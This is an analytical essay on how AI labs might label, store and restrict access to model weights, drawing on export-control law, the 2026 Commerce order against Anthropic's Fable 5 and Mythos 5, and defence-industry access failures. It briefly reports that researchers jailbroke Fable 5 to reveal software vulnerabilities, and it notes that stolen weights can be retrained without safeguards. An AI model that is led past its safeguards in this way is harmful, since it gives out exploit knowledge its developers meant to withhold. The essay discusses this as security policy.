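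Evaluation results need even more judgement. "The model scored 71 percent on the biology test" is probably harmless, but the same report may have an appendix with the exact requests that got past the safeguards, or answers that contain controlled information. People routinely paste results like these into slides and chat messages, and no program can reliably distinguish the harmless parts from the sensitive ones.

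An engineer who draws a part for a fighter knows what it is for, but an AI lab may not know how dangerous a model is until someone has tested it, by which time the weights have existed for weeks and people have copied them. The lab therefore has to guess the first label from what the model came from and how much training it had. It is safer to start with a high label and lower it after testing.

### How one checkpoint gets out

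Suppose a lab does nearly everything right. It keeps the final weights of an unreleased model in a separate store that 12 people can read. It logs every access, and an alarm goes off if anyone moves a file labelled "restricted" out of the store.

A training run crashes on a Friday, three weeks before it is due to finish. An engineer copies the latest checkpoint to the general research drive, where her debugging tools are. The drive labels every new file "internal" by default, and 900 people can read the copy. She finds the fault by Sunday and restarts the run. She means to delete the copy, but on Monday she has another crash to deal with.

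The run finishes and the final weights go into the store. The security team tests the alarm, which watches only for files labelled "restricted", and it works. Four months later an intruder steals the password of someone in an unrelated team, searches the research drive for large files and finds the checkpoint. He copies it slowly over several nights. The checkpoint isn't labelled "restricted", so the alarm doesn't go off. After a modest amount of extra training, he has a model nearly as good as the one in the store, with no safeguards.

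An investigator who checked the store afterwards would find nothing wrong. The 12 people behaved properly, the logs are complete and the final weights never left. As at Collins, the records are least useful for the file that mattered most, because nobody thought it was sensitive enough to record carefully. Unlike better locks on the store, a drive that labelled every very large new file "restricted" would have made a difference, and at worst it would have annoyed the engineer.

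### Are weights easier to label than drawings?

Labs arguably have the easier job. An aircraft maker has to classify many thousands of drawings, each by applying a legal test that experienced staff at RTX got wrong for years. A lab's weights come out of a small number of programs, in known formats and usually in enormous files. Nobody has to compare a checkpoint with a commercial equivalent to decide whether it is sensitive. The lab can write the rule into the training program once, so that it is applied to every checkpoint without staff having to remember it.

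Copies and derivatives of model weights multiply. Suppose a training run lasts 90 days and saves a checkpoint every six hours, for a total of 360, and the lab keeps one in ten, or 36. Ten teams then make five fine-tuned versions each and store every version in three formats, because smaller files with rounded numbers run faster. With the final weights, that comes to 187 files from one training run, not counting any distilled models. The defence industry has the same problem, and RTX's settlement calls for procedures to identify and mark "derivative drawings or derivative technical data".

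Still, 187 is far fewer than the number of drawings for an aircraft. The trouble is how much each one gives away. If a company mislabels 1 percent of 10,000 drawings, a spy who finds them all gets 100 parts of an aircraft and still can't build it. If each of the lab's 187 files has a 1 percent chance of missing its label, the chance that at least one is missing is about 85 percent, and one may be enough to give away nearly the whole model. (This assumes that the mistakes are independent. A faulty script might leave the label off all 187, and a good one might leave it off none.)

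The argument seems right about files that stay within the lab's official tools, but much weaker for copies people make by hand. A lab can partly address this weakness with a simple rule that anything a program writes after reading a restricted model is restricted too. But the rule also restricts a lot of harmless material, such as a chart of test scores, so someone must be able to lower a file's restriction level. That person will face requests from colleagues with deadlines, and will need clearer written guidance than the people who handled classification at United Technologies had.

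The lab will also learn of a needless restriction much sooner than a missing one. Someone will quickly complain if they can't open a file they need, but nobody has a reason to report a dangerous file left open, because it doesn't interrupt their work, and at Collins such a mistake went unreported for nine years.

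## Deciding who may have access

Once a company has labelled a file, it has to decide which employees may open it. Export law decides mainly by nationality. The alternative is to consider a person's behaviour and contacts, as the State Department already allows for some people who handle American military data abroad. The choice matters a great deal to AI labs because many of their researchers come from other countries. In June 2026, Anthropic learned that its foreign employees could no longer use its two most powerful models without a government licence.

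### Two tests for the same employee

A company can quickly check an employee's nationality from her passport or green card without judging her character, and two people doing the check will nearly always get the same answer. But nationality is a very weak indicator of whether she would give a file to someone who shouldn't have it.

The other test, of conduct and contacts, appears in section 126.18 of the ITAR, which covers foreign companies that already have approval to hold American military data and that employ people from third countries. For example, if a British firm has approval to hold a turbine drawing and one of its engineers is a Chinese citizen, the firm can rely on a security clearance from the British government or screen the engineer itself for "substantive contacts" with the countries on the ITAR's restricted list. According to Khawam and Schnabel, these contacts include regular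 travel to such a country, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, and ongoing business or financial ties. Nationality alone doesn't rule anyone out, but the firm must presume that an engineer with such contacts is a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

An American company can't use this exemption for its staff in the United States. A British firm may therefore be able to show the drawing to a Chinese engineer in Derby after asking about her travel and bank accounts, but an American firm would have to apply for approval to show it to her in Ohio and should expect a refusal.

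The two tests can disagree in both directions, as some invented employees of an American company show.

| Employee | Nationality | Conduct and contacts |
|---|---|---|
| A British citizen on a work visa who gave up her Chinese passport 20 years ago and has no remaining ties to China | The ITAR still count her as Chinese, so the company should expect a refusal | She passes |
| A US citizen who earns consulting fees from a firm in Beijing and flies there every month | He needs no licence | He fails |
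| A Chinese citizen with a green card who phones her parents in Chengdu every week | She needs no licence | It depends on how the screener treats family |

The woman with parents in Chengdu is the hard case, because nearly everyone who emigrates leaves relatives behind. If a weekly phone call counts as continuing contact with Chinese nationals, the test will exclude most employees who grew up in China, which makes it in effect a nationality test. If contact with family doesn't count, the screener ignores one of the easier ways for a government to put pressure on someone. A rule can't settle this in advance, so somebody has to judge each case.

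The contacts test also depends on honest answers, and someone whom a foreign intelligence service has already recruited will hide her contacts. A company can see an employee's passport, but it can't easily see her bank account or find out whom she met on holiday.

While an American company waits for a licence for a foreign employee, it must keep that employee away from the controlled work. The EAR let companies release certain technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but they have no comparable exception for nationals of China, which Khawam and Schnabel describe as the largest source of foreign-trained elite AI researchers.

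The ITAR's policy of denial for China is a bigger problem because a lab can't always tell in advance which rules will apply. An earlier article in Just Security argued that current models can probably generate information controlled under both the ITAR and the EAR. A tester who asks a model about missile guidance might get a vague textbook summary or something the State Department would regard as technical data, and she won't know which until she reads it. Khawam and Schnabel suggest keeping Chinese nationals out of work designed to draw out weapons-related answers, such as some tests of whether a model will help with biological weapons, and letting them use the models otherwise. This would still exclude people by nationality, but from a few projects rather than their whole job.

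### The order of 12 June

Anthropic's Mythos 5 model is unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Fable 5 is a version for general use, with safeguards meant to block that kind of work. Days after Fable 5 launched, Amazon researchers reported that they could still get it to reveal flaws in vulnerable code, according to NDTV. A method of getting past a model's safeguards is called a *jailbreak*.

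An administration official told the news site Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*). Anthropic described the jailbreak as minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the demonstration the company reviewed had found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

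On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring an "individually-validated license" before any export of either model, including deemed exports, to any country or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

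Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic switched them off for every customer that evening. The company said it couldn't block only foreign persons at short notice, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. It could have checked where a payment card was issued or where a connection seemed to come from, but neither would have shown a user's immigration status. A Chinese citizen with a green card may use the model in a Texas café, for example, but a British tourist on the same wifi network may not. Dean Ball, a former White House official, concluded that people should expect to have to prove their citizenship, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting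 foreign access*.

Checking individual customers wouldn't have been enough either. Many companies build a model into their own tools, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a deemed export could occur if a foreign employee used such a tool or if the company's systems automatically passed on the employee's request. A bank with one Anthropic account and 400 foreign employees would have needed its own internal firewall.

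Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, who could no longer do their jobs. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to vacate the order.

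Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. His second letter lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed in place. For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign employees therefore needed a licence to use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, the model that had alarmed the government.

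Lutnick admitted whole workforces because he was satisfied with their employers' safeguards. The exemption did not depend on an employee's nationality or conduct, so a Chinese engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5 while a British engineer at an unlisted one could not. A technology control plan is partly similar, since the government relies on the employer to control what its people do.

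Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). None of those commitments concerns which employees may use the models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls.

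Legion then dropped its lawsuit, and no court decided the question it raised. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Whether the order was legal

Lutnick relied on two provisions. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular item because there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will get it. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*,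 officials feared that such services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use Anthropic's models.

The notices BIS sends under powers like these are called "is informed" letters, because the government informs one company privately instead of publishing a rule. Commerce had already used them fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to another article in Just Security, but using one for an AI model was new.

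The order was much broader than its stated reason. Section 744.22 is about military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the order covered a Canadian who drafts legal software. The government could reply that a Chinese or Russian officer would be unlikely to sign up under his own name and could pay someone in Canada to do it for him. That would justify checking Canadians, but it doesn't obviously justify requiring a licence for every one of them. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying these grounds to every foreign person regardless of country or use.

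It was also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. BIS's position that potential access is not a release suggests that it doesn't. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights, design or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had treated the use of software on a remote server as outside its export rules when no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

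The government's best answer is that people could distil the model, rebuilding much of it by asking it enough questions. Access would then start to look like a slow transfer of the model. The Harvard essay compares this to sharing compiled programs, which the deemed-export rule doesn't cover even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct their source code. The comparison is legally sound, but it may understate the danger, because distillation can work without reproducing the original line by line.

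The Harvard essay's argument does not cover employees who handle the weights, who are in a different position from people who only ask questions. The essay quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who regards the weights as "the actual technology item itself". The order therefore had a stronger legal basis for the few foreign employees who could open the weights file than for the millions of people who could only type a question. Even the short-lived category for weights, 4E091, had exempted certain permanent employees.

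Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had, whether he had followed the consultation and public-notice steps in the 2018 act, and whether Anthropic had received a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that such letters don't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that the government had assessed the risk itself, and that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

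Some people defend the speed of the suspension. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for stopping the export first and arguing about the technical merits later. Tech Policy Press similarly argued that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated", so a government that waits for certainty may act too late. This argument is persuasive for weights, since nobody can recall a copied file. It is weaker for use on the lab's own servers, because Anthropic could cut everyone off within hours, and did. Users would have kept their knowledge of any software flaws they had already found, so a delay would have done some harm, but the harm would have grown day by day instead of arriving all at once.

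### What happened inside Anthropic

Very little is public about how Anthropic separated its foreign employees from the two models. Khawam and Schnabel write that the suspension kept the company's foreign-person employees from using them. When Reuters asked whether foreign-born staff would lose access, a spokesperson declined to comment. Nobody has reported whether American employees kept using the models, who could still open the weights, or how the company checked people's status.

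NDTV, summarizing New York Times reporting, says that executives had less than 90 minutes to take the models down and that management's explanations to staff changed several times. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee asked. These are bad conditions for asking people to follow a complicated new access rule, because an engineer who doesn't know why a barrier exists can't sensibly decide whether it applies to a colleague's request.

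A company with 90 minutes to block employees can easily block the wrong ones. Lutnick's letter covered foreign persons, which excludes green-card holders, but Anthropic's public statement referred to "any foreign national", which in ordinary speech includes them. If a manager had worked from the statement instead of the letter, the company would have locked out people who were legally entitled to keep their access. There is no evidence that this happened.

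Employees should still have been far easier to sort than customers. An American employer must verify that each new employee may work in the country, so it already holds some record of their status. With a few days' notice, a lab could match those records to user accounts and withdraw permissions individually. It would take longer to find all the shared accounts and automated programs through which people use a model indirectly. A foreign engineer might lose her own login and still get answers from a coding assistant that runs on the same model under a team account.

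The shutdown is good evidence that a lab that can't sort its users may have to give access to everyone or to no one. To avoid that choice, a lab has to record people's status and connect those records to its access system before an order arrives. The episode doesn't show that internal firewalls fail, because nobody has shown that Anthropic tried to run one for long enough to find out. It also isn't evidence about theft, because the order concerned what people were allowed to do, and no published account describes an employee trying to get round it.

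The barrier also had a gap that better software wouldn't have closed. The licence requirement applied to the two models, so a foreign researcher who had helped design Mythos 5 could no longer use it without a licence, but she still knew how her team had built it.

It is hard to tell whether the order reflected a general policy on foreign staff. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested it might have been political retribution for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge ruled in August that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, according to the lawyers Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026). In a related case, a divided appeals court let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit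 Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Both cases concern the Pentagon's decision, so they don't establish why Commerce acted.

### Whether to bar foreign staff

The idea of keeping foreign employees away from the best models predates the letter. According to reporting by The Information that Khawam and Schnabel cite, administration officials had suggested such a ban for all US labs, but industry objections kept it out of an early June executive order on AI.

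One argument for the bar is roughly that some governments can compel their citizens to help intelligence services and can threaten the families of those who refuse. Neither a lab nor an employee's friends can reliably find out who is under that kind of pressure, and a mistake with the weights would be permanent. A simple rule that a lab can apply quickly may therefore be better than a subtle one that depends on employees' answers about their travel, since a spy could lie. The argument is strongest for citizens of a few countries and for direct access to weights. It gives much less reason to stop a Canadian from using a model for ordinary work.

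The main objection to excluding foreign nationals is that American labs depend on them. Khawam and Schnabel quote figures from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology showing that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023. They also cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo, in which 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. An essay in Lawfare puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading labs at up to 70 percent, and concludes that a ban on foreign nationals would deny most of the labs' engineers access to their best models.

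The number of staff born or educated abroad can overstate how many people a ban on foreign persons would affect. Someone born abroad may have become a citizen or hold a green card, and someone educated abroad may have always been an American. Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical staff and 700 of them were born abroad. If 400 of the 700 now have citizenship or a green card, the ban affects 300 people. Khawam and Schnabel note that company-level figures aren't public, so outsiders can't do this calculation for a real lab. Still, losing 300 of 1,000 technical staff would badly damage most projects.

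Rival labs took the threat seriously. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The Information's reporting as described in The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). Labs have a commercial interest in saying this, but the talent figures suggest it is also true.

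Barring these researchers from the models protects the weights but could make leaks of know-how worse. China is the main alternative destination for these researchers and actively recruits them. A researcher who loses access keeps everything she knows about training the models, and she now has a reason to take that knowledge elsewhere.

Restricting access by nationality does not prevent theft by citizens. Aldrich Ames, an American-born CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two polygraph tests during that time. His case is also evidence against relying on vetting, because the CIA had vetted him far more thoroughly than any AI lab could.

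Nobody has the numbers needed to calculate how much a lab would reduce the risk of theft by barring citizens of countries of concern. Suppose that 1,000 employees can copy a lab's weights, that 100 of them are citizens of those countries, and that one in 1,000 of those citizens would steal the weights, against one in 10,000 of everyone else. Nationality would then be a very strong predictor, but the expected number of thieves would be 0.1 among the 100 and 0.09 among the other 900. Barring all 100 would remove a little over half the risk. Cutting the number of people who can copy the weights from 1,000 to 12, with the same mix of nationalities, would remove about 99 percent of it. A lab should therefore determine how few people need access to the weights before it considers their nationality. Limiting the number of people helps much less with the use of models and with know-how, because hundreds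 of researchers need both to do their jobs.

### Vetting people in proportion to their access

Khawam and Schnabel propose a technology control plan that matches each person's vetting to the harm their access could do. For most employees, the organization would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on the government's restricted-party lists. People who use unreleased models, or who test whether models can help with weapons or hacking, would go through a review of substantive contacts like the one in section 126.18. The few who can move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something closer to a government security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, a review of foreign influence and financial vulnerability, and continuing checks after hiring. Logging what people ask the models would cover some of what the vetting misses.

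The main strength of this proposal is that it puts the expensive checks where a mistake would do the most harm. It also treats a US citizen who receives consulting fees from Beijing as a possible problem, which export law does not. An employee can respond to the result, for example by giving up the consulting work, whereas she can't change where she was born.

The middle grade may be much larger than it sounds. If engineers use the newest internal model for everyday coding, "people who use unreleased models" could mean most of the technical staff, and the lab would need to review the travel and finances of hundreds of people. It could shrink the group by giving most engineers a slightly older model, but they would then work more slowly. For the top grade, the government can draw on records and intelligence that a private company can't see, so a lab that copies the clearance questionnaire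 doesn't get the same check. Khawam and Schnabel support their approach by citing decades of practice in other industries, which suggests that companies can run such a system but doesn't show how many thieves it has stopped.

Graded vetting still seems better than a general bar for most jobs at a lab, because it excludes fewer harmless people and also screens citizens. The choice matters less for the dozen or so people who can copy the weights, because a lab can vet a group that small very thoroughly and shouldn't trust any of them alone with the weights, whatever the vetting finds.

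### The limits that employment law sets

It is usually illegal for a lab to hire only US citizens, even as a security precaution. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers from rejecting someone because they are a refugee, an asylee or a recent green-card holder rather than a citizen. Export law lets these people see controlled technology without a licence, so an employer can't use it to justify a citizens-only rule.

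Several companies have paid settlements for screening workers too strictly by citizenship or immigration status. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 to settle with the Justice Department after it kept non-citizens and dual citizens off a project that involved ITAR documents. Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 the next year over job advertisements that demanded a particular citizenship status. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000, in part because it had required green-card holders to show a foreign passport when it hired them. General Motors had also settled a case in 2004 over giving foreign employees too much access to controlled data.

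The $365,000 penalty is so small compared with RTX's $200 million that a company looking only at the fines would exclude too many people. AI labs have a competing incentive, because a researcher whom one lab turns away can go to another.

Labs have more freedom with applicants on temporary visas, because the act's citizenship provisions don't protect them. A lab may generally refuse to hire such an applicant because she would need an export licence. But the Civil Rights Act protects everyone from discrimination by national origin. A lab can ask whether an applicant may legally see controlled technology, but it can't have a policy of rejecting people born in China.

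Both statutes allow certain distinctions that the government requires on national security or similar legal grounds. While Lutnick's letter was in effect, Anthropic could cite it as a written instruction. A lab that excludes Chinese nationals from weapons tests on its own initiative has a weaker legal defense, since no regulation clearly defines a model's answers as technical data. The lab has to guess how the State Department would classify an answer the model hasn't given yet, and an employee can sue if the guess is wrong.

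A conduct test reduces the risk of discrimination if the lab asks everyone in the same job the same questions. Asking only Chinese-born engineers about trips to Beijing would be discriminatory, and it would also miss an American consultant who had made the same trips. Even identical questions will flag people with family abroad more often, so the lab should be able to explain why each answer matters for the job.

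Most of the leading labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background checks. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background must tell the person what the investigation covers and get written permission. The person can also ask for a copy of the report. This is a sensible protection against errors and gossip, but it means that a lab checking for ties to a foreign intelligence service may have to show the suspect what it found. According to Khawam and Schnabel, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the act can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

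The federal government may be able to help with vetting. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued about a week before the letter to Anthropic, the president told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the memorandum doesn't require any agency to vet anyone or any lab to accept the help.

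Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. They would also have Congress override the California procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs. The arrangement would let labs benefit from intelligence they can't collect themselves, without revealing to a spy how he was detected. But an innocent employee couldn't correct a mistake she isn't allowed to see, and the lab couldn't check the agency's reasoning. If an agency advised against an engineer because she was born in Shanghai, the lab might not be able to tell that recommendation from one based on evidence of secret payments, and it would be applying a nationality test without knowing it.

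## Separating files, networks and affiliates

After a company decides who may open a file, its computers and staff have to enforce that decision every day, including with overseas contractors and colleagues who ask for something by email. Microwave Engineering, a Massachusetts antenna maker, had a written control plan that a government agency had approved, but its president still gave military data to a Chinese employee. At larger companies, the usual problem was that the computer system didn't stop unauthorized people from opening controlled files.

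### Boeing's company library

From 2013 to 2017, three Chinese employees at Boeing sites in China downloaded military technical data 25 times from the Boeing Library System, a digital repository for technical documents, according to the U.S. Department of State's charging letter. The files concerned the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters, the Apache attack helicopter, the E-3 radar plane and two air-launched missiles. The United States had cancelled one of the missiles, the nuclear-armed AGM-131, in 1991, but more than 20 years later employees who probably did not need documents about it could still download them.

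Boeing then disclosed that an unknown number of employees and contractors had downloaded military data on 80 more occasions between 2013 and 2018. They worked at Boeing's and its partners' sites in 18 other places, including Britain, India, Kenya, Morocco and Russia. The formal charges list only 17, leaving out Ukraine. Boeing couldn't work out where one document had been downloaded.

Government reviewers found that some exports to China had harmed national security, but the letter doesn't identify those exports or explain the harm. It gives no sign that any of these people were spies. The 105 downloads come to fewer than two a month across the whole company, and the three employees in China averaged about eight each over several years. An alarm for unusually heavy downloading would probably not have gone off.

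The letter doesn't explain how Boeing set permissions in the library or whether the files had the right labels, so we can only infer what would have stopped the downloads. The simplest rule would bar computers outside the United States from downloading military files. That would have stopped all 25 downloads in China and nearly all of the other 80, but it would also have blocked American staff on business trips and foreign staff whom the State Department had approved. It would not have stopped a foreign engineer in Seattle from downloading the files.

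A more precise rule would compare the label on each file with the nationality and approvals of the person requesting it. This would require correct labels, which Boeing's staff didn't always apply, and current records for every user, including contractors employed by other companies.

Boeing could also have let people open only the files for projects they were working on. The three employees in China presumably had no assignment on the F-22, so the library would have blocked their access without checking their nationality. This rule would have worked even if someone had labelled an F-22 drawing as commercial, provided it was filed under the right project. But engineers couldn't then browse old designs for ideas, which is much of the reason for having a company library.

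The project rule seems the best of the three for a library like Boeing's, with the nationality check added for files that have a military label. A wrong label would defeat only the nationality check, and an outdated project list would defeat only the project rule. A file with no label and no project should stay closed until someone supplies both.

### Logins at Intevac and FLIR

In the first half of 2007, a Russian engineer at Intevac's headquarters in Santa Clara, California, had a login and password that let him view and print drawings, blueprints and part numbers from a company server, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Intevac, Inc.* They were for a product used in making hard disks, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) controlled them for national security reasons.

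Intevac discovered the problem and applied for a licence on 5 June, but failed to block his access to the files while it waited. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) charged the company with three more releases, on 25 June, 12 July and 27 August. It counted these as an aggravating factor when it set the penalty, because Intevac knew by then that he needed a licence.

BIS granted the licence on 20 September, so the government was willing to let this engineer see these drawings. Intevac could have avoided the three extra charges by blocking his access to some folders for 15 weeks. Perhaps he couldn't do his job without them, though that isn't in the order. While a licence application is pending, somebody has to restrict the engineer's file permissions separately, and his manager has to find him other work.

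The licence didn't restrict anyone else's access to the server either. In May 2010, an employee of Intevac's subsidiary in Shenzhen used a company login to reach a server in Santa Clara and open an attachment containing controlled drawings. Intevac settled all five charges for $115,000 without admitting or denying them.

Export Law Blog complained that BIS "trampled over their own definitions" by treating a password as a release. The objection is fair for the 2007 charges, because the order describes what the login enabled the engineer to do but doesn't identify a drawing he opened. It doesn't apply to the Shenzhen charge, where the employee did open the file. BIS has since added a provision on passwords to the EAR, so the argument would be weaker for a company today.

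The thermal-camera maker FLIR had the same problem on a much larger scale. In 2018 it agreed to a $30 million penalty, half of it suspended, for a range of violations. About 1,350 foreign employees had access to military technical data on servers at 22 sites outside the United States. Torres and Creek (2018) explain in *FLIR Enters Into Consent Agreement with DDTC* that FLIR hadn't collected the citizenship information it needed to determine which of them required approval. The system also gave people access to files at FLIR sites in countries where they didn't work. According to *FLIR fined $30M under ITAR rules* (2018), the allegations involved employees who were dual nationals of Iran, Iraq, Lebanon and Cuba. The law firm Williams Mullen emphasizes that the data system lacked adequate controls, but better controls alone wouldn't have been enough, because FLIR didn't know which employees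 needed approval.

The servers held more than 1,400 controlled files, which with 1,350 people makes nearly 1.9 million combinations of a person and a file. People may have opened files in only a tiny fraction of those combinations, but FLIR lacked the records to find out. Boeing could at least give the government a count of downloads.

Clif Burns argued on Export Law Blog that the State Department had reversed its 2016 position that access alone is not an export, and that a company without complete logs would now have to answer for everything its staff could have opened. But in the passage he quotes, the department accepted that access doesn't prove viewing, and claimed only that FLIR had transferred the data its employees needed for their jobs. The department can reasonably assume that an engineer opened the drawings she needed for her work, but not that all 1,350 people opened all 1,400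 files. Even so, a company with no logs can't show that the department's assumption about what its employees opened is wrong.

FLIR had described some of these violations in four disclosures between 2008 and 2012. According to JD Supra, FLIR told the department in June 2014 that those disclosures had understated the problem and that it hadn't carried out the corrective measures it had reported as complete.

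### The approved plan at Microwave Engineering

From December 2009 to June 2010, Microwave Engineering gave a Chinese research scientist technical data on antennas that was controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The company paid $100,000 to settle the case. The law firm Steptoe considers the case unusual because State Department settlements normally cover many kinds of violation, while this one involved a single employee.

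The company had a technology control plan throughout. According to Greenberg Traurig, the Defense Security Service, the Pentagon agency that then oversaw security at defence contractors, had approved the plan, which barred all foreign persons from accessing export-controlled technical data. But the company's president, Rudolf Cheung, "repeatedly provided" the scientist with such data for five research and manufacturing projects, according to the charging letter quoted in Export Law Blog's *Delay in Filing Voluntary Disclosure Costs Company $100k* (2016).

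The company had several chances to stop the transfers. Thompson's *New ITAR Penalty for Unauthorized Technical Data Transfers* reports that the export compliance officer warned that the scientist couldn't take part in ITAR projects. On one project, the customer's confidentiality agreement stated that all the related information was under the ITAR. But staff didn't understand the term "foreign person" and thought data on a product still in preliminary evaluation wasn't covered. In May 2010 the compliance officer learned that colleagues were discussing specific projects with the scientist and took steps to limit those conversations.

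File permissions would have helped little here, because a company president can usually tell an administrator to change them and can always describe an antenna aloud without sharing a file. The compliance officer knew the rule but apparently had no power to enforce it against the president. Thompson argues that an "empowered official", an employee with independent authority over export approvals, should have been able to see the scientist's assignments and veto them. That would be an improvement, but a president who ignores the compliance officer may also ignore the empowered official, so the official also needs a way to appeal to someone above the president, such as the board.

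The case also qualifies the Defense Department auditors' 2004 finding that contractors under government security review did better than others. An agency that approves a company's plan has checked what the company intends to do, but someone still has to compare the plan with who is working on what to find out whether the company follows it.

### Boeing's contractors and subsidiaries

The other 22 of the 127 Boeing charges about foreign employees and contractors come from Australia and India. They involve fewer files than the library but show more clearly how data gets out during ordinary work.

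| What happened | Charges | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Three employees in China downloaded library files | 25 | A library that opens military files only to people on the project |
| Employees and contractors in 18 other places downloaded library files | 80 | The same rule, applied to contractors' accounts as well |
| Boeing's Australian subsidiary shared data with contractors whose employers were missing from its authorizations | 8 | A check of each contractor's employer before the account opens |
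| Three subcontractors gave classified data to an Australian contract worker who had changed employer | 1 | Access that ends when the worker's employer changes |
| Air Force One data reached five engineers in India inside a larger delivery | 5 | A check of every file in the delivery |
| An employee forwarded an email with Air Force One documents to two engineers in India | 2 | An email system that checks attachments against the recipient |
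| Boeing's Indian subsidiaries shared wiring diagrams with subcontractors' workers | 6 | A check of each worker's employer before sharing |

Boeing was working for the Australian government and hired local contractors through several staffing firms. The State Department's approvals for this kind of work name the companies that may share the data, and Boeing's subsidiary repeatedly failed to add the staffing firms to those approvals. The contractors may all have been suitable, but a computer system that recorded only each person's name and nationality would have let them in because it had no record of who employed them.

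Information about who may receive data easily goes out of date. One worker lost his right to classified data when he moved from an approved company to one that wasn't on the authorization, but subcontractors kept giving it to him. Boeing promised to apply to add his new employer, but took more than seven months to apply and then left the employer out of the application.

The Air Force One documents that reached Boeing's engineering centre in India in 2019 were sent along with a large package of technology controlled under the looser EAR. Boeing's promised fix didn't prevent the forwarded email of 2020. Training people to check formal deliveries may not have helped, because someone forwarding an email to a colleague is unlikely to think of it as a delivery. A warning from the email system as the message was being forwarded would have had a better chance of preventing the mistake.

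Insitu, a Boeing subsidiary that makes drones, was training five pilots from the Lebanese armed forces in Washington state, on condition that nobody discussed a certain data link with them. The training manager emailed the registrar about the limits, but the registrar "failed to notice" the message, and the pilots learned about the data link. (The government counted these charges separately from the 127.) If Insitu had removed information about the data link from the course materials, its instructors wouldn't have had to depend on someone reading an email.

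Like Boeing, BAE Systems' US subsidiary lost track of its approvals. According to Lester, the subsidiary disclosed that it had managed its agreements inadequately and lacked sufficient systems to track authorizations. One of the charges concerned data that went to a British supplier without authorization.

### The same faults in an AI lab

An AI lab could repeat these mistakes. Its staff share code, chat channels and *clusters*, the large groups of connected computers used to train and run models. The lab may rent the clusters from a cloud company and hire contractors to test models or write training examples.

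Boeing's library and FLIR's servers were apparently *open by default*, meaning people could read a controlled file unless someone had blocked them. Many software companies deliberately run their code the same way, because engineers work faster when they can read and reuse each other's programs. At a lab, that code may include the methods for training the next model. Suppose 2,000 people can read the whole code library and 150 of them work on training. If the lab closes the training folders to everyone else, it cuts the number of people who can read them by over 90 percent and leaves the general tools open to all. Some of the other 1,850 will occasionally have a good reason to look, so the lab needs a quick way to let them in, preferably for a few weeks at a time.

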